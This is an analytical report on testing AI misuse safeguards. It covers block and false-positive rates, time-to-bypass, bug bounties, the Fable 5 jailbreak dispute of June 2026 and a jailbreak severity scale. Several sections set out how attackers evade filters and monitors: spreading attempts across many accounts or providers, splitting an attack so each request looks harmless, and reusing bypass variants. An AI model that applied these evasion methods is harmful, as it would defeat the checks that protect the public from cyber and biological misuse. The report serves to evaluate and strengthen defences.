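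Other evidence gives some idea of the cost:

- Biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it lifted most of these blocks but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported.
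- Coding. A filter update in June made Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, Anthropic acknowledged.
- Benchmarks. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, cites Anthropic's own footnote, which attributes the gap to cyber safeguards, and says the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

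The benchmark comparison is the most useful of these for an outsider. Both versions use the same underlying model, so the gap between their scores measures the lost performance, including any loss from handing some tasks to a weaker model. But a benchmark of general computer work probably understates the loss for defenders, whose requests look far more suspicious.

A false-positive rate also depends on what the company counts as a false positive. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmless requests and the filter blocks 80, of which 60 fall within the safety margin. The rate is 8% if every block counts, or 2% if only unintended blocks count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which seems closer to the second count. This may explain how Fable 5.1 could have both a wider safety margin and fewer false positives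 than Fable 5 had at launch. A defender whose harmless request falls within the margin gets no answer under either definition.

A filter may block fewer requests because it has become more accurate or because the provider has lowered its standards. To tell which, testers also have to measure again how well it blocks harmful requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. That claim covers harmful requests in general, but for cybersecurity, OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

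### Time to bypass as a measure

The time experts need to bypass a filter reflects the difficulty an attacker faces better than a block rate does, because experts search for weak points. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal bypass that would get each system to answer requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to develop a new bypass for the second.

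By then, AISI had found a universal bypass for every system whose safeguards it had tested. It counted a bypass as successful only if it produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The announcement in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the result as an increase from minutes to several hours "between model generations". This makes it sound more general than it was. The 40-fold figure compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. The UK AI Security Institute itself stressed that progress had been uneven:

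- Some recent systems still gave way to basic, widely available bypasses. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, gives a range of about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different companies.
- On the same system, testers often found it much easier to get past the safeguards for requests outside biology.
- More capable models were not reliably harder to bypass. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition.

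The last finding suggests that safeguards don't necessarily improve along with the model, so a company has to invest in them separately. It also means that Fable 5's strength as a model is no evidence of how well its filters work.

Time to bypass is an imperfect measure. One team's result may reflect luck, so testers should ideally have several teams work separately and report all their times. If a team finds a bypass in seven hours this year and in five hours next year, the filters may have weakened or the team may have improved with experience. A novice would probably need far longer than AISI's experts to develop a bypass, but very little time to copy a published one.

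Even so, AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare.

### The hours of outside testing for Fable 5

Several outside groups tested Fable 5's cyber filters before the launch on 9 June. Most of their work was on Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar filters, instead of on Fable 5 itself. The main results in Anthropic's account are:

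| Tester | What they tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal bypass; two bypasses that worked on one task each |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days on a specific attack, about five more on a universal one | One working attack on a Firefox flaw and several simpler tasks; no universal bypass |
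| UK AISI | Fable 5's final launch filters | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, and sometimes several steps of an attack; no reliable completion of long tasks |

Three other groups had less success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without bypassing the filters. ALICE found that the filters blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but could not get the model to complete any of the set tasks. An unnamed partner tried 30 public bypass methods on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

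The public bounty's 1,000 hours is the most impressive figure, but it also needs the most careful interpretation. Participants succeeded twice in 100,000 attempts, a rate of 0.002%. They averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, though, so most attempts were probably quick variations on a smaller number of ideas. Participants also could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both restrictions, which real attackers might not face, among its reasons for caution.

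The 3/*n* limit can also apply to hours. If every hour had the same chance of producing a universal bypass, 1,000 hours without one would support a rate below one per 333 hours. Five people working full time would put in 333 hours in less than two weeks. Even if the bounty's result is taken at face value, it does not rule out a bypass that a small, determined group could find fairly soon.

AISI's faster progress suggests that its testing hours were not equivalent to the bounty's. Its testers may have been more skilled or had better access, or they may have counted partial success that the bounty would not have rewarded. AISI also warned that its results were interim, that it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks, and that the time it took did not measure how strong the filters were compared with others. The two days for Fable 5 and the seven hours from 2025 therefore don't establish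 a trend.

Anthropic said it expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's result is consistent with that expectation but does not strongly support it, because the testers were still improving their attack when the model launched.

### What "no universal bypass found" depends on

How much this result means depends on how likely the testers were to find a bypass, given their effort, skill and access. More hours do not make up for a lack of skill or access. A thousand people who each spend an hour trying well-known methods may learn less than one specialist who spends a month testing with access to the filter's scores.

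Companies could measure a testing team's chance of finding a universal bypass when one exists, rather than guess it. Suppose a company keeps five old versions of its filters, each with a universal bypass that the company knows about and the team does not. If the team finds a bypass in four of them in the time allowed, its chance is around 80%. If the team then finds no universal bypass in the new filters, the odds that none exists would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.2, or five. This estimate is rough because five versions are a small sample and weaknesses in the new filters may be harder to find than those in the old ones.

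For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That differs from finding no universal bypass, because severity on Anthropic's draft scale also depends on how much a bypass helps an attacker and how easily others could find it. A universal bypass that needed rare skills might score below critical. Comparing the two statements therefore doesn't show whether the filters became stronger between June and September.

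All of these figures are for filters older than those now in use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the new public model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong, but that description is not a measurement. OpenAI's 91.5% figure applies to GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra. For the September model, OpenAI reran the bypasses from earlier testing periods and ran new automated attacks.

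### Whether dangerous capability got through

An attacker can get past a filter and still gain nothing of value. The answer may be wrong, too vague to use, or no better than a weaker model's. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could follow it.

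Anthropic chose most of its test tasks so that two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete them. This is a sensible way to test blocking, since a failed attempt probably doesn't reflect a lack of ability. But a successful attempt shows only that the attacker got the model to do something an older public model could already do. Trajectory Labs' attack on Firefox has a similar limit. It got past the filters on Opus 4.8, so it did not show how much of the stronger model's ability an attacker could have reached on Fable 5.

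To measure that, testers need tasks that the reduced-safeguard version can do and the fallback model usually cannot. Anthropic's test on 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox browser is a good candidate. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a full working attack in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Suppose testers find a bypass of Fable 5 and, using it, get full working attacks in 30% of trials. The share of the extra capability that got through is:

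(30 − 8.8) ÷ (88.4 − 8.8) = about 27%

A result near 8.8% would mean that the bypass gave the attacker almost nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 already offers, while one near 88.4% would mean that the filters no longer protected anything on these tasks. Other benchmarks would work badly here. On CyberGym, for example, where models reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, a gap so small that testers would struggle to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one.

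Testers should also record which model wrote each answer. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A tester who counted those as failures of Fable's filters would overstate how much of the stronger model's ability attackers had accessed.

The lower figure in the calculation needs updating as other models improve. In September, OpenAI reported that the version of GPT-6 Astra available to users with approved cyber access scored 100% on ExploitBench. If a public model reached the same score with its standard safeguards on, a bypass that let Fable complete those tasks would give an attacker no new ability. Testers would then need harder tasks to detect a bypass that gave attackers new ability.

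## Testing against repeated and organised evasion

A filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests can still fail against someone who keeps trying, because that person may need only one success. Providers therefore also try to detect repeated attempts and close the accounts behind them. Testers have to measure how well this works separately from the block rate for single requests.

### How attempts add up

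Suppose each attempt gets past the filter with probability *p*, and the provider closes an account after *k* attempts. Someone with *m* accounts can make *k* × *m* attempts, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*km*)

If *k* is 10 and *m* is 20, the attacker gets 200 attempts. The table compares two filters in this case and some variations of it.

| Situation | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% |
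|---|---|---|
| One account, ten attempts | 10% | 1% |
| 20 accounts, ten attempts each | 87% | 18% |
| 200 accounts, ten attempts each | Almost 100% | 86% |
| 20 accounts, but the provider closes them all after 30 attempts in total | 26% | 3% |

A filter that is ten times better cuts the chance from 87% to 18%, but an attacker can undo nearly all of that by opening ten times as many accounts. In the last row, the attacker uses the accounts one after another and the provider realises after the third that they are linked, which cuts the chance from 87% to 26% without any change to the filter.

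The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which real attempts often aren't. If the 200 attempts are really 20 ideas with ten near-copies each, and all the copies of an idea succeed or fail together, the attacker in effect has only 20 attempts. At *p* = 1%, this lowers the chance of at least one success from 87% to 18%. Learning from earlier attempts raises the chance. Suppose *p* is 0.1% on the first account and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each new account, to 2% on the twentieth. The chance of at least one success is then about 88%, compared with 18% if *p* stays at 0.1%.

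Testers can check for learning by recording each account's success rate separately. They should also state what counted as a success, because the formula covers getting one harmful answer, while a complete cyberattack may need dozens.

### The accounts an organised group can run

Twenty accounts is a small number for an organised group. The best public evidence of this comes from disputes over distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). They used resellers, who replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. With ten attempts per account, a network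 of that size would have about an 86% chance of getting past a filter at least once, if the filter fails once in 100,000 attempts.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used 18 US models, including Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they presented no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

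Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, rejected the accusations and called them a deliberate attack on the country's progress in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had already discussed the subject with the US Commerce Department in July, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters also reports that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. The US agencies also accept that the technique has legitimate uses. Much of the argument is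 therefore about whether the conduct was acceptable, a separate question from how many accounts the companies used.

The evidence that large pools of accounts exist is fairly good, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. Anthropic described shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Google documented similar attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models, according to Just Security. However, the 24,000 accounts are only the ones Anthropic found. Outsiders don't know how many it missed, so they cannot work out what share of such accounts its monitoring catches.

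The case is weak evidence about the cyber and biology filters, because most requests in a distillation campaign look harmless. Anthropic's example is a request for the model to act as an expert data analyst, which those filters should allow. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, and a provider would probably not let an account continue that long if it kept triggering a cyber filter. The accusation about Fable 5 is more relevant to the filter meant to detect people harvesting the model's answers. If Moonshot did train on Fable 5's answers, some harvesting got through, but that alone does not show how much the filter stopped.

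### Misuse that single requests do not reveal

A provider can detect some patterns, such as distillation, only by looking at many requests together. The same can be true of a cyberattack if a group divides the work among accounts so that each request looks like ordinary programming. The filter may then classify every request correctly and still miss the attack.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured this problem and tested a defence in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. An ordinary monitor, which examined one conversation at a time, caught essentially all the attacks confined to one conversation but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts. Their monitor groups similar requests from different users and adds up weak grounds for suspicion. When a group's total passes a threshold, an AI model examines the related conversations together. This monitor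 caught the attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for around 99% of traffic.

The researchers used three measures that would also work for a commercial service:

- Recall. This is the share of campaigns in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request.
- False-positive rate. The researchers counted harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something, instead of single requests.
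- Time to detection. This is the number of steps the attacker completed before the monitor flagged a harmful one. A campaign that the monitor missed counts at its full length.

Recall alone can overstate how well a monitor works, because a campaign counts as caught even if the monitor stopped it only at the last step. Time to detection corrects for this by measuring how long the campaign ran before the monitor caught it.

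The test used simulated traffic with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. Harmful conversations probably make up a much smaller share of traffic on a service with hundreds of millions of users, so testers need to run their campaigns inside the real service to learn how well such a monitor would work there. The researchers also spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. To their surprise, it also caught ordinary bypass attempts, because attackers reused variations of the same attack on different accounts. Attackers who learn from their earlier attempts may therefore make their attempts easier to link together.

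### Linking related accounts

Providers can look for accounts that pay with the same card or send requests with coordinated timing. The September advisory also recommends watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, since most genuine customers increase their usage more slowly.

To test this, a team could open 40 accounts in eight groups of five, with the permission of a few senior people at the provider. The accounts in some groups would have several features in common, while those in others would have only one. The team would then send requests that the filters should block, and record for each group:

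- how many requests it sent before the provider closed the first account
- what share of the other four accounts the provider found, and how quickly
- whether the team could open replacements afterwards.

A provider that finds one account in a group may easily find the rest, so a test with 40 accounts in eight groups is closer to eight independent trials than to 40. Even if the provider found all eight groups, it could miss up to about 31% of similar groups, at 95% confidence.

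Innocent people also share payment cards and internet connections, for example when a small firm pays for its staff's accounts. The test should therefore include groups of colleagues doing ordinary work, and the team should record how many of their accounts the provider closes.

One recommendation in the advisory could spoil such a test. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, the agencies want providers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers without telling the account holders. Providers are supposed to tell researchers and outside evaluators, but they cannot warn testers whose accounts they have not identified. Those testers might receive deliberately worse answers and conclude that the model lacked an ability. The provider should log every altered answer and give the testers their part of the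 log when the test ends.

### Raising the cost of an account

Some defences keep a history of each user's requests, so that several mildly suspicious ones can together lead to a block. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found this approach promising, but it depends on the user keeping the same account or some other stable identifier. Someone who opens a new account starts with a clean history, so the defence works better if new accounts are hard to get.

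Identity checks limit *m* in the formula by making each account more expensive. An attacker with $4,000 could buy 800 accounts at $5 each and make 8,000 attempts, which would almost certainly be enough to get past a filter that fails 0.1% of the time. If identity checks raised the price to $200, the attacker could buy only 20 accounts and make 200 attempts, and the chance of getting past the filter would be 18%.

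Testers can measure how much money and time it takes to get a working account by sending fictitious applications, like those that would test a company's vetting, through every route the provider offers. They should also record how many applications succeed. Routes with discounts or special permissions need particular attention. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Security research programmes matter most because they can lead to a model with fewer safeguards.

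### Offline monitoring and 30-day retention

In the earlier example of offline monitoring, testers ran 20 attacks and the monitoring team noticed 15 within two days. Reporting "two days" as the average time to detection would leave out the five attacks that nobody noticed. Testers should publish the share of attacks detected within an hour, a day, a week and 30 days. They should also record how far each attack had progressed, because an AI agent can do a great deal of damage in an afternoon. Detecting such an attack after two days would be too late to stop it, but the monitoring team could still prevent the next one and warn the victim.

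Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, in force since 9 June, applies to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their later versions on every platform that offers them, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. (Anthropic's "covered models" label is separate from the executive order's "covered frontier models".) Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. Stored traffic can reveal people sending hundreds of slight variations of a request in the hope that one will work, an example given in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

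Stored traffic should also let the provider find earlier uses of a bypass it has just learned about. Testers could use an unreported bypass from ten accounts over three weeks, then report it from an eleventh and ask the provider to find everyone else who had used it. Finding eight of the ten within a day would be good evidence that the stored data is useful. The testers should also run a two-month campaign, since the monitors may not connect its beginning with its end if the early traffic is no longer stored.

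### The privacy cost

Stored conversations can contain a company's source code, a patient's history or a lawyer's advice, any of which could leak. To limit the risk, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read conversations, for example after an automated system has flagged them. It says a tamper-proof log records each time a reviewer opens one. An auditor could check this by asking a reviewer to open several test conversations and then looking for the entries in the log.

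Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, still objected and wanted zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no requests or answers after processing them. Anthropic relaxed the rule less than three months after introducing it, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Eligible organisations can now use Fable without retention for their own internal applications until a replacement system is ready for them. The real-time filters still apply to their requests.

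The replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems search the data for signs of serious misuse and alert the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system in August. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act.

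Alerting the customer should work well when a thief has stolen one of its accounts, because the customer wants to stop the thief. It could fail if the person misusing the model is on the team that receives the alerts. A tester could arrange harmless imitation misuse with a customer's management, then record who receives the alert, how long they take to act, and whether the provider steps in if they ignore it. The tester should also check whether the system can connect accounts at different customers or only those within one organisation. In the second case, a group that spreads its work over ten organisations might go unnoticed.

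Neither company's announcement gives figures for how much stored traffic improves detection. Testers could measure this by running the monitors on the same 20 campaigns with no history, seven days of history and 30 days of history. If the monitors detected six campaigns with no history, 17 with seven days and 18 with 30 days, it would be hard to justify keeping everyone's data for the extra 23 days.

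Account linking also intrudes on privacy, because a provider has to compare the payment details and behaviour of customers who have done nothing wrong. A monitor like the one Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built also shows an AI model parts of several users' conversations at once. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for OpenAI, Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can give customers technical guarantees about how a safety system handles their data. Such guarantees would help with privacy, but testers would still have to measure how much misuse the system finds.

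### How fast a provider repairs a filter

When a provider learns of a bypass, it must retrain the filter or otherwise block the method before many people use it. For the most severe bypasses, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A tester could check this by reporting a new, serious bypass late on a Saturday night, then recording when the provider confirms it, when the first block takes effect and when the final repair reaches every cloud platform.

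The June repair of Fable 5 gives only a rough idea of how quickly Anthropic can fix a safeguard. The government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic announced the retrained filter on 30 June, so the repair took at most 18 days from the order. But the model was offline during that time, and a repair to a running service would be more urgent and probably harder to test thoroughly.

Anthropic reported that the new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had close to a 1% chance of getting through, independent of the others, someone who tried 200 times would have up to an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the model's answers may be too vague to help an attacker even when the filter fails. After a fix, testers should repeat the technique many times and check whether any answers that get through would be useful to an attacker.

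To find out whether a repair holds, testers can withhold some variations of the bypass from the provider. Suppose they know of 20 and share ten. If the retrained filter blocks all ten but only four of the others, the provider has taught it to recognise the examples without fixing the underlying weakness. The testers should repeat the test after a month and after each later update, and record how many more harmless requests the filter blocks than it did before the repair.

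### Warnings between companies

Each provider sees only the attempts on its own service. If an attacker divides 200 attempts equally among four providers whose filters each fail 1% of the time, each provider would calculate a 39% chance that at least one of the 50 attempts it saw succeeded. The chance that at least one of all 200 succeeded is 87%.

When customers use Fable through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google, so investigating related accounts may require both companies and Fable's developer to cooperate. According to The Next Web, the campaigns in the September advisory also went through intermediaries that strip identifying details from requests, leaving the model's developer with fewer details to compare.

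Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The agencies want companies to go further and match suspicious activity across all their services. SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established way to share information on that scale, and that the agencies did not name anyone to organise it or specify what legal protections the companies would need.

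Two willing companies could still test the warnings they already exchange. With written permission from both, testers would open related accounts at each company and misuse the accounts at the first until it closed them. They would record how long a warning took to reach the second company and how many of the related accounts that company then found. Shared warnings can also spread mistakes, so a customer whom one company wrongly suspects can lose access to several services. The testers should include a few warnings about innocent accounts and record whether the second company investigates before closing those accounts.

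## Judging a reported bypass: the Fable 5 case of June 2026

When someone reports a bypass, the provider and any government involved have to reproduce it, compare the result with what weaker models can do, grade its severity, fix and retest the filter, and decide who may use the model in the meantime. In June 2026 the decision on access came first. US officials restricted Fable 5 within about a day of hearing about a bypass from Amazon, and Anthropic published most of its evidence on the bypass's severity more than two weeks later.

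### From launch to shutdown and back

Many details of the first few days come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources on both sides.

- 9 June. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. A source close to the company said it had told the government about the launch several times in advance and that officials had not objected.
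- 11 June. In the evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.
- 12 June. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1pm, according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The export-control directive followed at about 5:30pm. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10pm.
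- 26 June. The government allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected US institutions.
- 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter to Anthropic, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).
- 1 July. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5.

The two sides disagree about how Anthropic behaved. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic dismissed the bypass as isolated, and that the shutdown would not have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. The source at Anthropic said officials gave no details of the threat when they set the 90-minute deadline. But Anthropic had probably seen Amazon's report by then. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, relays a claim that Anthropic's choice of an outside expert to review the report may have helped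 bring on the controls. That could be true only if the review came before the controls. Dated messages between Amazon and Anthropic would show how long Anthropic had to respond, but Kahn found it unclear when Amazon first made contact.

Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had commercial reasons not to damage the company. Those incentives make it less likely that Amazon invented or exaggerated the problem, but they don't show that officials understood the report correctly.

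### Reproducing the report

Anthropic accepts that the bypass was real, so the main dispute is about how useful the model's output would be to an attacker. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others.

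Outside researchers had almost no chance to reproduce the result. Fable 5 was public for less than four days before the shutdown, and it came back with a different filter. Anyone who read about the technique and wanted to try it against the June filter needed Anthropic to provide the old version. CAISI apparently had this access, since Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards.

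A reproduction also has to establish which model wrote the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that before the shutdown even professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable's underlying model or a weaker one was answering. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to a weaker model was 100%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic at first planned to hide this switch for requests about developing AI models, but reversed the decision after complaints. A useful report would therefore include the full answers, the model that wrote each one, the date, the product and the number of failed attempts.

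### Comparing the output with weaker models

Anthropic tested whether other models could produce the same output and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. One of them was Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Fable.

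If the comparison was fair, it is strong evidence that these answers gave attackers nothing new. Judging its fairness requires knowing how often each model succeeded and whether all of them received the same information. Suppose Fable finds a flaw on every attempt, and a weaker model finds it once in 20 attempts at a tenth of the price per attempt. Both models can find the flaw, but an attacker would pay twice as much per flaw with the weaker one, which gives Fable a small advantage. If the weaker model needed 2,000 attempts, Fable's advantage would be large.

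The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were already known, according to Kahn's summary of an outside review. Anthropic says the technique exposed no cyber capabilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its account does not make clear whether anyone tried the technique on harder problems and failed, or whether the report contained no hard problems.

Testers could settle this by trying Amazon's technique with Fable 5 on the Firefox test, where Mythos 5 far outperformed Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's reading would be right for tasks like these. If it did much better, the bypass would be more serious than the examples in the report suggest.

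### How serious outsiders thought it was

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that Fable had given the kind of help defenders need and that this was not a bypass of its guardrails. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research ..." Moussouris has long experience in this field and, unlike most commentators, had read the report. But Anthropic chose her, and an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", so her review was unlikely to persuade the people making the decision.

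Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. According to the letter, models of Mythos's class are good at finding flaws and writing attacks but "not uniquely good", and GPT-5.5, Kimi and other Claude models can review code similarly. The signatures show that many specialists found the argument plausible, but signers did not have to repeat the test.

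The letter also conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If that is true, Fable's filters protect a valuable capability, and a bypass that exposed it would matter more than the letter implies.

The Center for AI Safety took the risk more seriously. It pointed out that Anthropic had considered the version without safeguards too dangerous to release. It argued that if people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable could also pose a foreseeable risk to national security. An administration official made a similar argument to Axios, saying that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

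This argument depends on how much of Mythos's ability the bypass released. Kahn writes that it did not release the most powerful part, the ability to find several flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. Even so, an easy bypass with harmless results can be a warning that a similar technique might produce worse ones, which was a good reason to investigate quickly. The public evidence does not show that officials had found a more dangerous version before they acted.

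### Grading the bypass on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that part of the problem was the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a bypass is. In early July it published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has four axes:

| Axis | High score | Low score |
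|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many kinds of attack | The technique works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | The technique works on the first or second try | The user needs many attempts and great skill at prompting |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

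The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scorer stops and rates the bypass CJS-0.

The calculated level is a minimum, so a scorer may raise it but not lower it. A scorer might raise it, for example, because the bypass revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, no fix is likely soon, or attackers could combine the bypass with another open one. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a basic database attack of the sort found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

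Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the level depends on the date. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used Java software Log4j, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a bypass that gets a model to find this flaw. The capability gain would have been large then, when by assumption no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, because that rule applies within one assessment, and a new assessment starts from the tools available at that time.

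Anthropic called the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by 30 June "minor". Based on its evidence about weaker models, the Amazon bypass would score zero for capability gain and so be rated CJS-0, even though Anthropic itself had described the technique as relatively simple and the press had since written about it. If an independent scorer gave the capability gain a 1, the scores for ease and discoverability would also count, and both could be high. Most of the disagreement between Anthropic and its critics is therefore about whether the capability gain score is zero.

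### Who sets the baseline and who scores

Anthropic chose the models for the June comparison and decided what counted as the same result. The draft scale leaves similar room for choice, because it counts weaker AI models as existing tools, but it is unclear whether that means with their safeguards working or bypassed. The difference could be large, since FAR.AI found dozens of universal bypasses for Grok 4.5. If a bypassed Grok counts as an existing tool, the weakest filters in the industry would lower the severity scores of bypasses at every other company.

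This may be reasonable for judging what an attacker gains today, but it would be a poor test of whether a provider's filters work. A bypass that scores CJS-0 because a rival's model is badly protected could become serious when the rival improves its filters. An independent body could reduce the room for choice by selecting the comparison models itself.

Adding the scores can also give very different bypasses the same total. Suppose each axis ran from 0 to 4 and counted equally. A bypass that produced expert-level work on one vulnerability but was secret and very hard to use would total 4, and so would one that scored 1 on every axis. The first could do far more damage if a capable government's hackers found it. A scorer could use the discretion to raise its level, but wouldn't have to.

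Providers usually score reported bypasses themselves, and they benefit from low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, so admitting a serious bypass hurts their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity. Testers have the opposite interest, since a serious finding makes their work look more valuable. The rule against lowering a score gives limited protection because a provider can give a low score at the start.

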